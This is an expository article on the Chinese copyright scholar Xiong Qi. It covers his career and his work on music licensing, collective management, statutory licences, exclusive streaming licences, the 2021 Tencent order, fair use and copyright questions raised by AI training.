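# Xiong Qi (熊琦): Chinese Copyright Scholar at Huazhong University of Science and Technology

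## Xiong Qi's career and the copyright terms needed to follow it

Xiong Qi (熊琦) is a Chinese copyright scholar who worked first at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law and later at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST), both in Wuhan. Xiong wrote for years about how owners license songs and other works before turning to artificial intelligence.

Developers train generative AI systems on very large numbers of existing texts, pictures and recordings, many of them copyrighted, and the systems then produce new material of the same kinds. In *人工智能生成内容著作权规制的全球趋向与本土路径*, Xiong and Zhang (2024) compare how different countries regulate AI-generated content and divide the copyright problem into questions about output and input. The output questions are whether the new material counts as a "work" that copyright law can protect (its copyrightability) and who would own it. The input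 question is whether a developer may lawfully use other people's works on that scale for training.

Chinese courts have not settled either question. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI, but it took no position on copyrightability or training. An (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, written for the business news outlet Yicai, that the drafters disagreed too sharply about both. Judges therefore still apply the general rules of the Copyright Law, and Xiong's articles are about what those rules permit.

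### Posts and affiliations

The dates in Xiong's career come mainly from the short author notes that Chinese law journals print with their articles. The earliest note, from February 2011, accompanies Xiong (2011), *论著作权合理使用制度的适用范围*, an article on the scope of fair use. It lists Xiong as a doctor of law and a researcher at Zhongnan's Intellectual Property Research Center, so Xiong had completed the doctorate by then.

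By February 2014 Xiong was an associate professor at the same centre, according to the note to Xiong (2014), *音乐著作权许可模式的转型路径选择*, on music licensing. A July paper, Xiong (2014), *Web 2.0 时代的著作权法*, covers copyright in works that internet users create and share. According to its note, Xiong also supervised master's students and led a project on industry interests and the reform of collective copyright management under the National Social Science Fund, China's state programme for social research. Xiong was still an associate professor at Zhongnan in early 2015, when a Shanghai law review published Xiong (2015), *著作权公共许可的功能转型与立法应对*, on public licences.

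Four years later, Xiong's affiliation had changed. Xiong (2019), *知识产权法与民法的体系定位*, discusses where intellectual property law belongs in relation to civil law. A note to the paper, dated February 2019, lists Xiong as a professor, doctoral supervisor and vice-dean at HUST Law School, and as a researcher at two specialised bases. One, under the Supreme People's Court, studies the theory of judicial protection for intellectual property, and the other, under the National Copyright Administration, studies international copyright. These posts connect Xiong with China's highest court and its copyright regulator, but they do not by themselves show that Xiong contributed to any ruling or regulation.

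In January 2022 the same journal published Xiong (2022), *移动互联网时代著作权专有许可限制规则释疑*, on exclusive licences. The accompanying note lists only the professorship and the role of doctoral supervisor, omitting the vice-deanship and the two research posts. Because the research posts are missing too, the editors may have just printed a shorter note, so the omission is weak evidence that Xiong had left the vice-deanship. But nothing after 2019 confirms that Xiong still held it. The November 2024 article with Zhang Wenyao gives the pair's affiliations as HUST Law School and a HUST research base on the judicial protection of intellectual property. The second is probably the Supreme People's Court base under a shorter name.

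These notes do not include the university that awarded Xiong's doctorate, the year of any degree, the supervisor or any visits abroad. Xiong moved from Zhongnan to HUST between early 2015 and February 2019, but the exact year is unknown, as are Xiong's titles in 2026. Xiong is a different person from the criminal lawyer on Wuhan University's staff page *Xiong Qi* (2017) and from the economist on Huaqiao University's page *Xiong Qi*, whose name is written with the same two characters.

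### Who owns a streamed song

A song on a streaming service can illustrate most of the terms in Xiong's articles. A songwriter writes the tune and the words, a singer performs them, and a record company records the performance.

The song first has to qualify as a work. An quotes officials of the Supreme People's Court who read Article 3 of the Copyright Law as requiring a work to have a human creator, be original and take some form of expression. A work is original if it comes from its author and shows some creative choice, whatever its quality. A dull tune that the songwriter made up will usually meet this test. A note-for-note copy of an old folk melody is not original, however long the copying took. A tune that exists only in the songwriter's head is not a work because it has not yet been expressed.

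Copyright in a musical work normally belongs first to the songwriter, or to the composer and lyricist together. The exception is what Chinese lawyers call a legal-person work. For example, the law treats a company as the author of its anthem if the company directs the writing, the anthem expresses the company's will, and the company bears responsibility for it.

Chinese law also gives the singer rights in the performance and the record company rights in the recording, and classes both as "related to copyright". A platform that lets listeners play tracks on demand needs permission for the musical work, the performance and the recording, as Wang (2019), a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, explains in *著作权法限制音乐专有许可的正当性*, an article on exclusive music licences. Singers commonly sign their rights over to the record company, so the platform may get permission for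 the performance and the recording from that company, and permission for the musical work from the songwriter's representatives.

Cover versions show why it matters to distinguish the rights in a musical work, a performance and a recording. A second singer who records the same song makes a new performance and a new recording, and owes nothing to the first singer or the first record company. Both versions still use the songwriter's work, so whoever controls that work can affect every version of the song, while control of a famous recording covers only where people can hear that recording.

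Streaming has also changed how songwriters and performers are paid. They used to receive a percentage of sales. Streaming services pay them from subscriptions and, for free listening, from advertising revenue, as the economist Ruth Towse describes in *与数字打交道* (2022). Because there are no disc sales to count, the parties have to agree on how to divide the pooled revenue.

### Ways of giving permission

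A licence is the owner's permission to use a work in a stated way. The simplest arrangement is a separate contract between each owner and each user, which works well enough for one song but badly for a catalogue. If 10,000 songwriters each sign with 20 streaming services, they need 200,000 contracts. If they all authorise one body, and that body signs with each service, only 10,020 contracts are needed.

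A collective management organisation gathers rights from many owners, licenses them together, collects the fees and shares them out. It usually sells a blanket licence, which lets a radio station, for example, play anything in the repertoire for one fee. Xiong's 2014 article on Web 2.0 explains that this saves transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding an owner, bargaining and enforcing the deal. With standard terms, nobody has to negotiate each use separately. But the saving depends on stable parties and predictable uses, a condition that professional songwriters and broadcasters could meet but millions of internet users can't. A blanket licence can also be a poor deal for someone who needs only a few songs, because the fee covers the whole repertoire.

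A collective management organisation can ordinarily license only what its members have entrusted to it. Under extended collective management, a model from the Nordic countries, the law also lets it license works whose owners never joined. Official drafts for the third revision of China's Copyright Law proposed something similar.

Collective management organisations also sue on their members' behalf, and AI companies are now among the defendants. The German organisation GEMA sued the American AI music company Suno, alleging that Suno had trained its model on protected works from GEMA's repertoire without permission, as People's Daily reported in *AI音乐，应补上版权这一课* (2026).

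An exclusive licence goes to only one licensee. If the record company gives one platform an exclusive streaming licence, rival platforms cannot lawfully stream the recording unless that platform is allowed to sublicense it and chooses to. Under Chinese law, the licensee can stop even the owner from using the work in the same way, unless the contract provides otherwise. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to grant the same licence to others. Exclusive licences became common in China's copyright market. According to Xiong, owners and internet companies used them in place of collective licensing.

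A public licence works in the opposite direction, because the owner publishes standard terms and anyone who follows them may use the work. The practice began in software. The GNU General Public License allows people to copy and modify a program on condition that they pass on their own versions under the same terms. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation founded in 2001, drew up licences for almost every other kind of work. Xiong's 2015 article sets out the four conditions from which an owner can choose:

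- users must credit the author;
- users may not exploit the work commercially;
- users may not alter it;
- users who build on it must share the result on the same terms.

A songwriter could thus let fans remix a song freely and still charge an advertiser for using it. The songwriter keeps the copyright, which makes the licence's conditions enforceable. However, the songwriter cannot license rights that somebody else owns. If a record company owns the recording, a Creative Commons licence on the tune lets fans sing it themselves but not copy the record.

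### When the law removes the need for permission

Permission is no longer needed once protection expires. In China, the economic rights in a song by an individual author last for the author's life plus fifty years. Those in a performance last fifty years from the performance, and those in a recording last fifty years from when it was made. A recent recording of an old song can therefore still be protected after the rights in the song have expired.

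A statutory licence lets others use a copyrighted work without the owner's consent if they pay and meet set conditions. China has one for sound recordings. Once somebody has lawfully recorded a song, another producer may make a new recording of it without asking the songwriter, provided the producer pays and the songwriter has not declared that such use is prohibited. A 2012 draft amendment would have abolished that opt-out and opened each song to other producers three months after its first recording came out. Songwriters and record companies objected strongly, as Wang recounts, and the opt-out survived. The licence covers making a new recording, but not streaming the song on a platform or copying the first producer's recording.

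Fair use (合理使用) goes further, since the user need not ask permission or pay. American courts decide fair use by weighing several open-ended factors, but Article 24 of China's Copyright Law starts from a list of twelve situations, plus a thirteenth item for other circumstances provided by laws or administrative regulations. A listener may use the song for private study or enjoyment, and a critic may quote a reasonable amount of the lyrics in a review. Amateurs may perform it if they charge the audience nothing, pay the performers nothing and have no profit motive. The user must normally name the author and the title. These limits on copyright also apply to the rights of singers and record companies. A commercial streaming service fits none of the twelve situations, so it needs licences.

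Being on the list is not enough. Article 24 also requires that the use must not affect the normal use of the work and must not unreasonably harm the lawful rights and interests of the copyright owner. Together with the list, these two conditions make up the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties and which China wrote into Article 24 itself in the 2020 revision of the law, in force since June 2021. Before that, the two conditions stood in the law's implementing regulations. A use has to pass every step:

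1. It must fall within one of the situations that the law specifies.
2. It must not interfere with the normal use of the work, which for a song includes the sale of streams and licences.
3. It must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Some harm is tolerable, so a court has to judge how much is too much.

When a listener copies a track to play at home, the use is on the list as private enjoyment, and one such copy will rarely disturb the market for the song. If the listener then posts the file online for strangers to download, the use is no longer private and fails the first step. It would probably fail the second as well, because the free file competes directly with licensed streaming.

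AI training is harder to fit into this list. None of the twelve situations mentions it, and the thirteenth item applies only if another law or regulation permits the use. While the Supreme People's Court was drafting its 2026 opinion, opponents of fair use for training similarly argued that the existing rules leave no room for it. They also warned that models may reproduce works from their training data or generate material that competes with them, which bears on the second and third steps. Supporters answered, in An's summary, that training resembles human learning and usually doesn't affect the normal use of a work. They added that the owners are so scattered that a developer could not afford to seek permission from each one. This last argument concerns transaction costs, which collective management organisations exist to reduce.

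## Work on music licensing and collective management, to 2015

For much of the twentieth century, the companies that owned copyrights also controlled how works reached the public. Record companies, for example, owned recordings and sold the discs. Internet platforms changed this by distributing works that other people owned, and in his early articles Xiong examined how copyright law should respond.

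Copyright owners depend on licence fees and want to earn as much as possible from each permission at the lowest cost, while platforms depend on large audiences and want works to spread as widely and cheaply as possible. Xiong calls the first aim licensing efficiency and the second dissemination efficiency. Xiong's article on public licences cites *互联网产业驱动下的著作权规则变革* (中国法学, 2013), also by Xiong, for an earlier analysis of the clash between the two industries.

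Lawmakers can respond by changing who holds which rights, or by leaving the rights alone and making them easier to trade or pool. Xiong generally prefers the second course, for reasons that go back to the 2011 article on fair use. There Xiong argued that a convenient new technology is no reason to override the market. Fair use should apply only where a use serves the public and the market has failed, either because the parties cannot make a deal or because the use has wider benefits that nobody pays for. The most important test is whether the use harms the work's potential market.

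### What a million songs would cost

Suppose a new streaming platform wants a million songs, which belong to 200,000 songwriters with five songs each. Tracing the owner of a song costs $10, and negotiating with an owner costs $100. All figures in this example are illustrative. If it signed a separate contract with each songwriter, the platform would spend $10 million on tracing and $20 million on bargaining before it paid any royalties.

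Now suppose that one collective management organisation represents 90% of the songs and that negotiating a deal with it costs $1 million. The platform still has to trace and bargain with the 20,000 owners of the other 100,000 songs, which costs another $3 million. Extended collective management would bring those owners under the same deal unless they opted out.

A statutory licence removes the need to bargain over price, because the law or an official body sets it, but users may still have to trace copyright owners. American law, as Xiong described it in 2015, required a record producer to notify the owner of every song it used, pay monthly and report its uses in detail. The producer could file the notice with the Copyright Office instead only if it could not identify the owner. A platform with the same duties would have to trace the owner of each of its million songs.

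| Route | Tracing owners | Bargaining | Total before royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Collective licence covering 90% of songs | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Extended collective licence, no opt-outs | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Statutory licence with notice to each owner | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The pattern follows a distinction in Xiong's 2015 article on extended collective management, *著作权延伸性集体管理制度何为*. Statutory licensing mainly saves negotiation costs, while collective licensing mainly saves search costs. The table leaves out royalties, but much of Xiong's case against the cheaper routes is about who sets the royalties.

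### Two centuries of American music copyright

In *美国音乐版权制度转型经验的梳解与借鉴* (2014), Xiong looked for evidence in the United States, which had faced most of China's music copyright problems decades earlier. The article was written under the same National Social Science Fund grant (number 13CFX91) as the one on user-created content.

Until the late nineteenth century, American music publishers sold sheet music much as other publishers sold books. Then came the player piano, which played music from a perforated paper roll. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the song. The publishers turned to Congress, which gave them a right over "mechanical reproduction" in 1909. But one manufacturer, Aeolian, had already signed up publishers who controlled most of the market, and its rivals feared a monopoly. Congress therefore added a statutory licence that let any manufacturer record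 a song for a fixed fee.

Restaurants and bars were too scattered for songwriters to police public performances one by one, so in 1914 songwriters and publishers founded a private collective management organisation, ASCAP. It won a Supreme Court ruling in 1917 that such venues had to pay. When radio stations found ASCAP's fees too high, they set up a rival, BMI. The Justice Department brought antitrust cases against both in 1941 and made them stop some abuses of their market power.

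Xiong concludes that new technology prompted these reforms but that bargaining between industries decided their content. The bargaining had the advantage that companies knew what they needed better than legislators did, but it also let established companies obstruct newcomers. Recordings were in wide use by the 1930s, but Congress did not give them copyright until 1971. Even then, publishers and broadcasters kept record companies from gaining a right to payment for broadcasts.

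The same method failed when music moved online. Congress extended the old rights to the new uses, so one transmission could involve several rights and owners. A service offering downloads needed a statutory licence for the song and a negotiated licence for the recording. On-demand streaming required the record company's direct consent, while most internet radio could use recordings under a statutory licence. The million-song platform would therefore have to license the same catalogue more than once. Congress held hearings on reform every year from 2004, but the industries had not agreed on a solution when Xiong wrote.

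Xiong warned that China had copied foreign rules without the conditions that made them work. When China passed its first Copyright Law in 1990, its music industry had barely begun to operate as a market. The government later set up the collective management organisations itself and protected them from competition. Xiong points to the 2010 scheme for karaoke fees, under which up to half of the royalties collected each year went to management costs.

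The article proposes several changes:

- Owners should be free to found their own collective management organisations.
- Owners and users should negotiate fees, with courts stepping in only if the talks fail.
- One organisation should be able to license all the rights in a song, in competition with others that do the same.
- A single right of public communication should replace the separate broadcasting and internet rights, and a permanent download should count only as copying.

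The American history only partly supports these proposals. Xiong wanted China to move towards lawmaking led by industry, which had ended in deadlock in the United States. Xiong answers that China had no music lobby strong enough to block reform, but also recounts in the same article how protests by Chinese copyright owners made the drafters drop the revised statutory licence for recordings.

The proposal for competing organisations has a similar weakness. Xiong criticises the American system partly because platforms had to deal with several organisations, sometimes for the same kind of right. If three Chinese organisations each represented a third of the million songs, the platform would still need a deal with all three. The organisations would compete for songwriters, who could choose the best terms, but not for the platform's business. The platform would gain mainly because each deal covered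 every right in a song.

### The case against broad statutory licensing

In *著作权法定许可制度溯源与移植反思*, Xiong (2015) returns to the player-piano compromise to ask what statutory licences are for. Chinese officials defended them as a way to spread works and serve the public. Xiong argues that Congress had the narrower aim in 1909 of settling a dispute between an old industry and a new one and preventing a monopoly. Later American licences followed the same pattern. One helped cable television companies retransmit programmes in the 1970s, and another helped satellite companies do so from 1988.

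On this view, a statutory licence should be temporary and give way to any agreement the parties reach, but in practice it tends to stay. Congress created the satellite licence for five years and was still extending it when Xiong wrote. Record companies wanted to keep the 1909 licence because its fee worked as a price ceiling. No producer would agree to pay a songwriter more than the law required. According to Xiong, the publishers' deal with Aeolian had set a royalty of 10 cents a roll. The statutory fee was two cents a song and stayed there until 1978, according to Xiong's American study.

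Under a fixed fee, the million-song platform would pay as much for a hit as for a song that hardly anyone plays. The owner of the hit would lose money, and the platform might overpay for the obscure song or leave it out. Xiong thinks legislators cannot easily correct this because they do not take part in the market and learn too late how demand has changed.

China had a more basic problem, because users rarely paid. Xiong quotes the National Copyright Administration's own finding that in twenty years almost no user of a statutory licence had met the duty to pay. Chinese law also didn't require users to notify owners or report uses, as American law did. Statutory licences were therefore much cheaper to use than any other kind, which gave broadcasters and publishers a strong reason to ask for more of them.

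Xiong therefore favoured abolishing the statutory licences for newspaper and magazine reprints, new recordings of songs and broadcasting. He argued that competitive markets already existed in those fields and that collective management could replace the statutory licences. He would have kept them for textbooks and online course materials in compulsory education, because the state keeps textbook prices low and publishers could not afford to negotiate for every text. Publishers would still have to notify the copyright owners, pay on time and publish a record of what they used.

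Xiong's main evidence that collective licensing can replace statutory licensing is the Harry Fox Agency, which American music publishers set up in 1927. Record companies obtained their song licences through it and hardly used the statutory procedure. The agency always bargained under the statutory price ceiling, as Xiong acknowledges. Its success shows that a collective can handle the paperwork at scale, but not whether publishers and record companies would have agreed on prices without the ceiling, or what those prices would have been.

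### Why not extend collective management to everyone?

Extended collective management looks cheapest in the table, and Chinese officials wanted to adopt it. Xiong opposed their plan but defended the original Nordic model. In the 1960s, Nordic broadcasters asked for a compulsory licence. Copyright owners suggested collective management instead, because they wanted to keep control over how others used their works.

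The Nordic model depends on three safeguards. The organisation must already represent a large share of the owners in its field, its standard licence terms must come from free negotiation with its own members, and owners who are not members must be able to opt out. British regulations of 2014 let owners opt out before or during a scheme, and withdraw only some of their works.

Xiong found that China lacked these safeguards. The draft law exempted owners who objected in writing, but it did not require the organisation to tell outsiders that it was licensing their works, so the 20,000 songwriters in the example might never learn that they had something to object to. The existing organisations did not have broad support either. Music platforms mostly signed contracts directly with record companies, even though separate contracts cost more to arrange. Xiong concluded that neither side liked the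 organisations' terms and that extending the organisations' power would make things worse. In Xiong's view, China first needed antitrust rules for them.

### When the users are also the authors

A platform whose users upload their own songs and remixes cannot list the works it needs to license, as a platform offering a million existing songs could, because its catalogue changes constantly and each user may be an author, a distributor and a listener at once. In the 2014 article on music licensing models, Xiong blames both the music industry and the platforms for the lack of a solution. Copyright owners refused to change their business models for the internet, and platforms tried to use their technology to dominate the music industry. Any reform would have to protect the core commercial interests of both.

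In his 2014 article on user-created content, Xiong rejects a proposal by some American scholars to let people share works freely for non-commercial purposes and compensate owners through a levy on devices and internet services. The scheme would remove the need to trace or bargain with anyone. He objects for much the same reason that he opposes broad statutory licensing, which is that owners could no longer set a price or try new ways of selling their work.

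Xiong proposes instead that the law treat the platforms as collective management organisations. A platform would have to obtain permission from owners, and could then set the terms on which its users may copy, share or adapt the works. Unlike a traditional organisation, it already deals with its users directly and knows what they do. Apple's iTunes store, for example, charged one price for every song, although record companies wanted to charge more for popular ones. Xiong thinks the single price suited listeners who bought many songs and used them in the same way.

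Public licences could set the terms for users. They began as a protest against strict copyright, but Xiong argues that they had become a business tool. A platform can let people use works freely, earn money from advertising or paid extras, and share some of it with the owners. The songwriters in the example might accept this if the platform paid them, even though listeners paid nothing.

However, users of freely licensed works still have to check which conditions apply, and a remixer may find that the licences for two songs do not allow them to be combined. The licences are also difficult to enforce, because a contract binds only the people who made it, and someone who copies a remix may have no contract with the original songwriter. Xiong proposes making it unlawful to remove the licence terms from a work, and letting the songwriter sue for copyright infringement when anyone breaks them.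 An American appeals court allowed such a claim over open-source software in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

### Large owners and large platforms

Voluntary licensing can favour whoever already controls the most songs or the most listeners. Wang later raised this objection to exclusive licences, warning that one platform could come to control the main way people listen to music. Xiong had seen a similar danger in platforms that act as collective managers. The article on user-created content cites the Chinese online encyclopedia Hudong Baike, whose terms treated everything its users wrote as work the company had commissioned. It also cites Facebook's attempt in 2009 to claim the copyright in users' posts, which the company abandoned after users protested.

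Xiong's answer is to ban exclusive terms. Platforms could not require authors to transfer their copyright or promise to license nobody else, so a songwriter who disliked one platform's offer could go to another, and rival platforms could obtain the same songs. The ban helps most when there are several platforms of similar size. If one platform has nearly all the listeners, the right to license its small competitors is worth little, and the ban does not address the royalty the large platform offers.

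The argument against statutory licences has the same gap. Xiong says that Chinese broadcasters and publishers were far stronger than authors because the state limited how many of these companies could operate. Without the statutory price, authors would have to bargain with them directly. Collective management could even the balance, but only after the reforms that Xiong was still asking for. A later article on copyright contracts, *著作权合同中作者权益保护的规则取舍与续造*, accepts that Chinese authors face many unfair terms and lack organisations that could bargain for them. It proposes to remedy this through contract law, by requiring a valid contract to list each right it covers, with the purpose, duration and royalty, and by giving authors more ways to end an exclusive licence.

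Licensing became more urgent on 8 July 2015, when the National Copyright Administration ordered online music services to stop distributing songs without permission. Platforms with few licensed songs suddenly lost large numbers of users, according to the law firm Han Kun in *在线音乐江湖之法律解读*. Platforms now needed large catalogues, and many secured them through exclusive licences, which Xiong later defended against new restrictions.

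## Work on exclusive licences, fair use and the civil code, 2016 to 2022

The exclusive licences that platforms signed after the 2015 order led to a public dispute. In 2017 Tencent bought exclusive online rights from Universal, Warner and Sony, the three largest music groups. Its rival NetEase lost much of the three groups' music when its sublicence ended that August. Xiong joined the debate that year with an online commentary, *让听歌变得简单* ("making it simple to listen to songs"), which Wang cites in his 2019 article.

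Xiong's earlier work compared the costs of different kinds of licence. The Tencent dispute raised the wider question of when a legislature, court or regulator may override a contract between a copyright owner and a platform. Part of Xiong's answer depends on his view of where copyright belongs in the legal system.

### Copyright law and the civil code

While China was drafting its Civil Code, scholars disagreed over whether to put intellectual property law into it or write a separate intellectual property code. In the 2019 article on civil law, Xiong opposed both and argued that copyright, patents and trademarks should each keep their own statute.

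One reason Xiong gave was that intellectual property law had developed separately from civil law and had more in common with commercial law. Businesses shaped many of the rules of commercial law themselves, and those rules spread across national borders. Similarly, rival industries bargained over the content of the American music statutes that Xiong had studied in 2014. On this view, copyright law should exist alongside civil law, as commercial law does, with its own rules for its own market.

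Xiong's other reason was that the rules for physical property do not suit intangible things. Only one person at a time can drive a car, but thousands can stream the same song at once without using it up. The three kinds of intellectual property also differ. Copyright arises when an author creates a work, a patent requires an application, and an owner can keep renewing a trademark. Xiong thought a single code would contain few common rules and many exceptions.

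The Civil Code that China adopted in 2020 has no book on intellectual property, and the three statutes remain separate. That matches Xiong's recommendation, but it is not evidence that the article influenced the drafters.

The comparison with commercial law suits Tencent and a global record company, which can look after themselves in a negotiation, better than it suits a songwriter, who often cannot. Xiong's later article on copyright contracts addresses this partly by borrowing from the Civil Code. Where the Copyright Law has no rule on ending an exclusive licence, Xiong would have courts apply the Code's rules on ending contracts by analogy, and treat paid and unpaid licences differently. Xiong wants the law to strengthen authors' position when they sign, rather than guarantee their earnings afterwards.

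Xiong also found more freedom in copyright law than in ordinary property law, which generally recognises only the types of right that a statute creates. China's Copyright Law ends its list of owners' rights with "other rights" that owners should enjoy. In an article on this clause, *著作权法定与自由的悖论调和*, Xiong argues that it gives judges and contracting parties a legal basis for dealing with business models the legislature did not foresee. However, neither the legislature nor the courts had worked out how to interpret it.

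### Should the law limit exclusive music licences?

Wang thought that it should, but he rejected the simplest argument, that exclusive licences create monopolies. Every copyright is a right to exclude other people, so this would be an argument against copyright itself. It also does not explain why exclusive licences for novels and films had caused no similar dispute.

Wang's explanation is that people use music differently from books and films. Few can enjoy a song by reading the score, so they need a performance, and each singer's is different. They also play short songs repeatedly and want a large choice, so a platform with a small catalogue will attract few listeners. Readers could still buy printed books, and film audiences could go to the cinema. But online services brought in 96% of China's music revenue, according to 2017 industry figures that Wang cites, so a listener who could not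 find a song online had almost no other way to hear it.

Wang proposes separate remedies for songs and recordings. If a songwriter lets only one producer record a song, the public may never hear another singer's version. Wang would therefore let a second producer who cannot agree on reasonable terms with the songwriter ask the National Copyright Administration for a compulsory licence, at a fee based on market rates. An exclusive licence for a recording does not prevent new versions, but a platform that collects enough of these licences can take over the market. For recordings, Wang would limit how long an exclusive licence lasts but leave the price to the parties, because record companies have fewer sources of income than songwriters and an official price might reduce the most important one.

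In the 2019 article, Wang also responds to Xiong's earlier argument that China could abolish the statutory licence for new recordings because the field was already competitive. Wang argues that competition between buyers can reduce musical diversity, because the exclusive licence goes to the highest bidder. Wang agrees with Xiong that collective management would be better than compulsory licensing, and Chinese regulations already forbid collective management organisations from granting exclusive licences. But the three global groups had not entrusted their online rights to China's music copyright society, so collective management was not yet a workable alternative.

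In the January 2022 article, Xiong defends exclusive licences, arguing that they made transactions safer and licensing more efficient than collective licensing did. Xiong adds that communication technology had reduced the earlier disadvantages of exclusive licences.

Suppose ten record companies want to license their music to five platforms. Licensing each platform separately would take 50 contracts. If one platform obtains exclusive licences from all ten companies and sublicenses the music to its four rivals, 14 contracts are enough. That platform then performs many of the functions of a collective management organisation.

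But the saving depends on sublicensing, and the platform that grants sublicences, unlike a collective management organisation, competes with the companies that need them. Tencent's refusal to renew NetEase's sublicence showed how the arrangement could fail. *Tencent, NetEase Bury the Hatchet With Music-Sharing Deal* (Dou, 2018) reported that the two companies reached a new deal in February 2018 to share more than 99% of their music libraries, but only after the National Copyright Administration stepped in.

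Xiong objected to this kind of official pressure. In *论著作权法中的"行政介入"条款*, Xiong and Zhu (2020) accept that official campaigns against piracy had done some good, but argue that officials should intervene in the copyright market only to protect the public interest and otherwise respect private agreements. The 2022 article adds that nobody in the dispute could point to a clear legal basis for restricting exclusive licences, so restrictions that came from official meetings and penalties were unstable and hard to predict.

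Xiong also rejects three legal routes that others had suggested: copying a foreign limit on exclusive licences, imposing a duty to contract by analogy with the rules that make some businesses serve everyone, and treating the licences as an abuse of a dominant market position. Xiong thinks none of them fits China's legal system or the way Chinese platforms do business.

Wang's account of American law partly supports Xiong's doubts about copying it. Congress limited exclusive licences for on-demand streaming in 1995, in the same law that gave record companies a new right over digital performances. Wang describes the limit as part of what they gave up in return for that right. Chinese record companies already had the equivalent right, so they would get nothing in return for a limit. A time limit might not help small platforms much either, because two rich platforms could take turns holding the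 exclusive licence.

Wang has the stronger argument about the effect on listeners. He accepts that they would welcome a single platform with nearly every song, a stable price and improving service, a prospect he associates with Xiong's 2017 commentary. But he doubts that it would last without competitors. Lower licensing costs would not remove this problem, because a platform with no serious rivals can keep the savings.

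Xiong's defence is also in tension with the 2014 proposal to ban exclusive terms on platforms that act as collective managers for their users. They are compatible if the ban protects individual authors who must accept a platform's standard terms, while record companies can negotiate for themselves. But an exclusive deal between two powerful companies can still harm smaller platforms that had no part in it.

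### The 2021 order against Tencent

The competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, intervened on 24 July 2021, but its case was about a merger. In July 2016 Tencent had acquired 61.64% of China Music Corporation, which owned the Kugou and Kuwo music services, without notifying the regulator as the Anti-Monopoly Law required. In its penalty decision on Tencent (2021), the regulator found that the merger had restricted competition or might do so.

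At the time of the merger, Tencent had about 34% of monthly users of online music platforms and China Music had about 49%. Together they held more than 80% of the market's songs and more than 80% of its exclusive songs. They were also each other's closest competitors, since 73.6% of the users who left Tencent's QQ Music went to China Music's Kugou or Kuwo. The regulator concluded that newcomers would depend on sublicences from the merged company, which could also outbid them by paying record companies large non-refundable advances.

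The regulator ordered Tencent and its affiliates to:

- end their exclusive agreements for online music within 30 days and sign no new ones, apart from limited exceptions;
- stop demanding better terms than competitors received, unless they had a good reason;
- stop using high advance payments to raise competitors' costs, and base their offers on factors such as actual use and what users paid.

Tencent also had to pay a 500,000 yuan fine, the legal maximum at the time for an unreported merger, and report on its compliance every year for three years. It gave up its exclusive rights, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Gives Up Exclusive Music Rights on Regulator Orders Shares Rise*.

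The order was stricter than Wang's proposal in most cases, but it applied only to one company.

| | Ordinary limit on exclusive licences | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| American law of 1995 | One year, for on-demand streaming of recordings | Two years if the owner has no more than 1,000 recordings; no limit if the owner licenses at least five services and each gets a large enough share |
| Wang's proposal | One year, for streaming and downloads of recordings | Licences covering few recordings; platforms that sublicense to enough independent rivals |
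| Order against Tencent | No exclusive licences, for songs or recordings | 30 days for new releases; three years for independent musicians |

The Anti-Monopoly Law let the regulator order a company to sell shares or assets, or take "other necessary measures", to restore the situation before the merger. According to K&L Gates' *China Antitrust Update* (2021), the regulator first used this power against an unreported merger in the Tencent case. Slaughter and May's *Continued focus on tech* points out that the regulator chose to control Tencent's behaviour, although it could have unwound the deal.

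Less than six months later, Xiong argued that a ban on exclusive licences should not count as one of these necessary measures. The regulator's own figures give this objection some support. Before the merger, Tencent had 3.14 million exclusive songs and China Music had 1.3 million. Banning exclusive licences therefore did not restore the market of 2016, when two large rivals both used them. Breaking up the merged company would have come closer to doing so, without restricting its contracts.

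But a break-up would have separated businesses that had been together for years. The ban dealt with one of the main ways the merger could keep competitors out, and the exceptions allowed short exclusive releases. The order is easier to defend as a remedy for this merger than as a general rule about copyright contracts, but officials presented its effect broadly. The annual enforcement report of the anti-monopoly bureau (国家反垄断局), *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, lists ending exclusive rights in online music among the bureau's achievements.

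The evidence on whether competition was already recovering is mixed. The regulator found that the share of Tencent's main competitor had grown from less than 6% to nearly 18% since the merger, and that short-video platforms might enter the market if they obtained enough music. Both findings support Xiong's view that technology can weaken the effects of exclusivity. But it also found that fewer new platforms had entered after the merger, and the competitor's growth included the years after officials had helped it regain access to Tencent's catalogue.

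### How far courts may stretch fair use

Xiong's preference for clear legal limits also shaped his work on uses that need no licence. Before the 2020 revision, courts repeatedly faced online uses that fitted none of the twelve situations on the fair-use list. Some judges turned to the American doctrine of transformative use, under which copying is more likely to be fair if it gives the material a new purpose or character.

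Chu Xiang (2022), in *ネットワーク社会における中国著作権法権利制限規定の改正と課題*, describes how Chinese courts cited American doctrines that had no basis in Chinese legislation to go beyond the list. This helped them decide individual cases sensibly, but their judgments diverged from the statute and the law became less certain.

Chinese law already allowed people to quote a published work to comment on it or explain a point. In *著作权转换性使用的本土法释义*, Xiong (2019) argued that courts should treat transformative use as part of this exception and then apply the rest of the three-step test. Under this approach, judges could interpret the listed exceptions generously but could not create new ones.

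For example, a critic might show ten seconds of a film in an online video to explain why a scene fails. The proposal would probably allow this, because the clip supports the critic's comment and is unlikely to replace the film. A holiday video that uses a whole song as background music neither comments on the song nor explains anything. Remixes are harder to classify, because a remix that mocks the original song is commenting on it, but one that borrows the chorus for its sound may not be. Xiong wanted to protect the many online creations that build on existing works, and how many of them the proposal protects depends on how broadly judges interpret "explain".

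The critic's video also fits Xiong's 2011 theory that fair use should correct market failures. A film company has little reason to sell a licence for a hostile review, so bargaining may fail even though the public benefits from the criticism. The holiday video doesn't have this problem if the song's owner is willing to sell a licence.

Other scholars wanted the list to be more flexible. A 2014 draft of the Copyright Law would have added "other circumstances" to the twelve situations. In *解读"三步检验法"与"合理使用"*, Zhang Chenguo argues that the draft misunderstood both the three-step test and American fair use, but still favours a more open rule. Zhang suggests a judicial interpretation could let courts consider whether a use serves the purpose of the exceptions and whether people could have foreseen that it would be lawful. Courts could then use the American fair-use factors to help apply the other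 two steps.

Zhang's approach would adapt more easily to new technology, but results would be harder to predict than under Xiong's. The legislature stayed closer to Xiong's position in 2020, when it again declined to give courts a general power to add exceptions.

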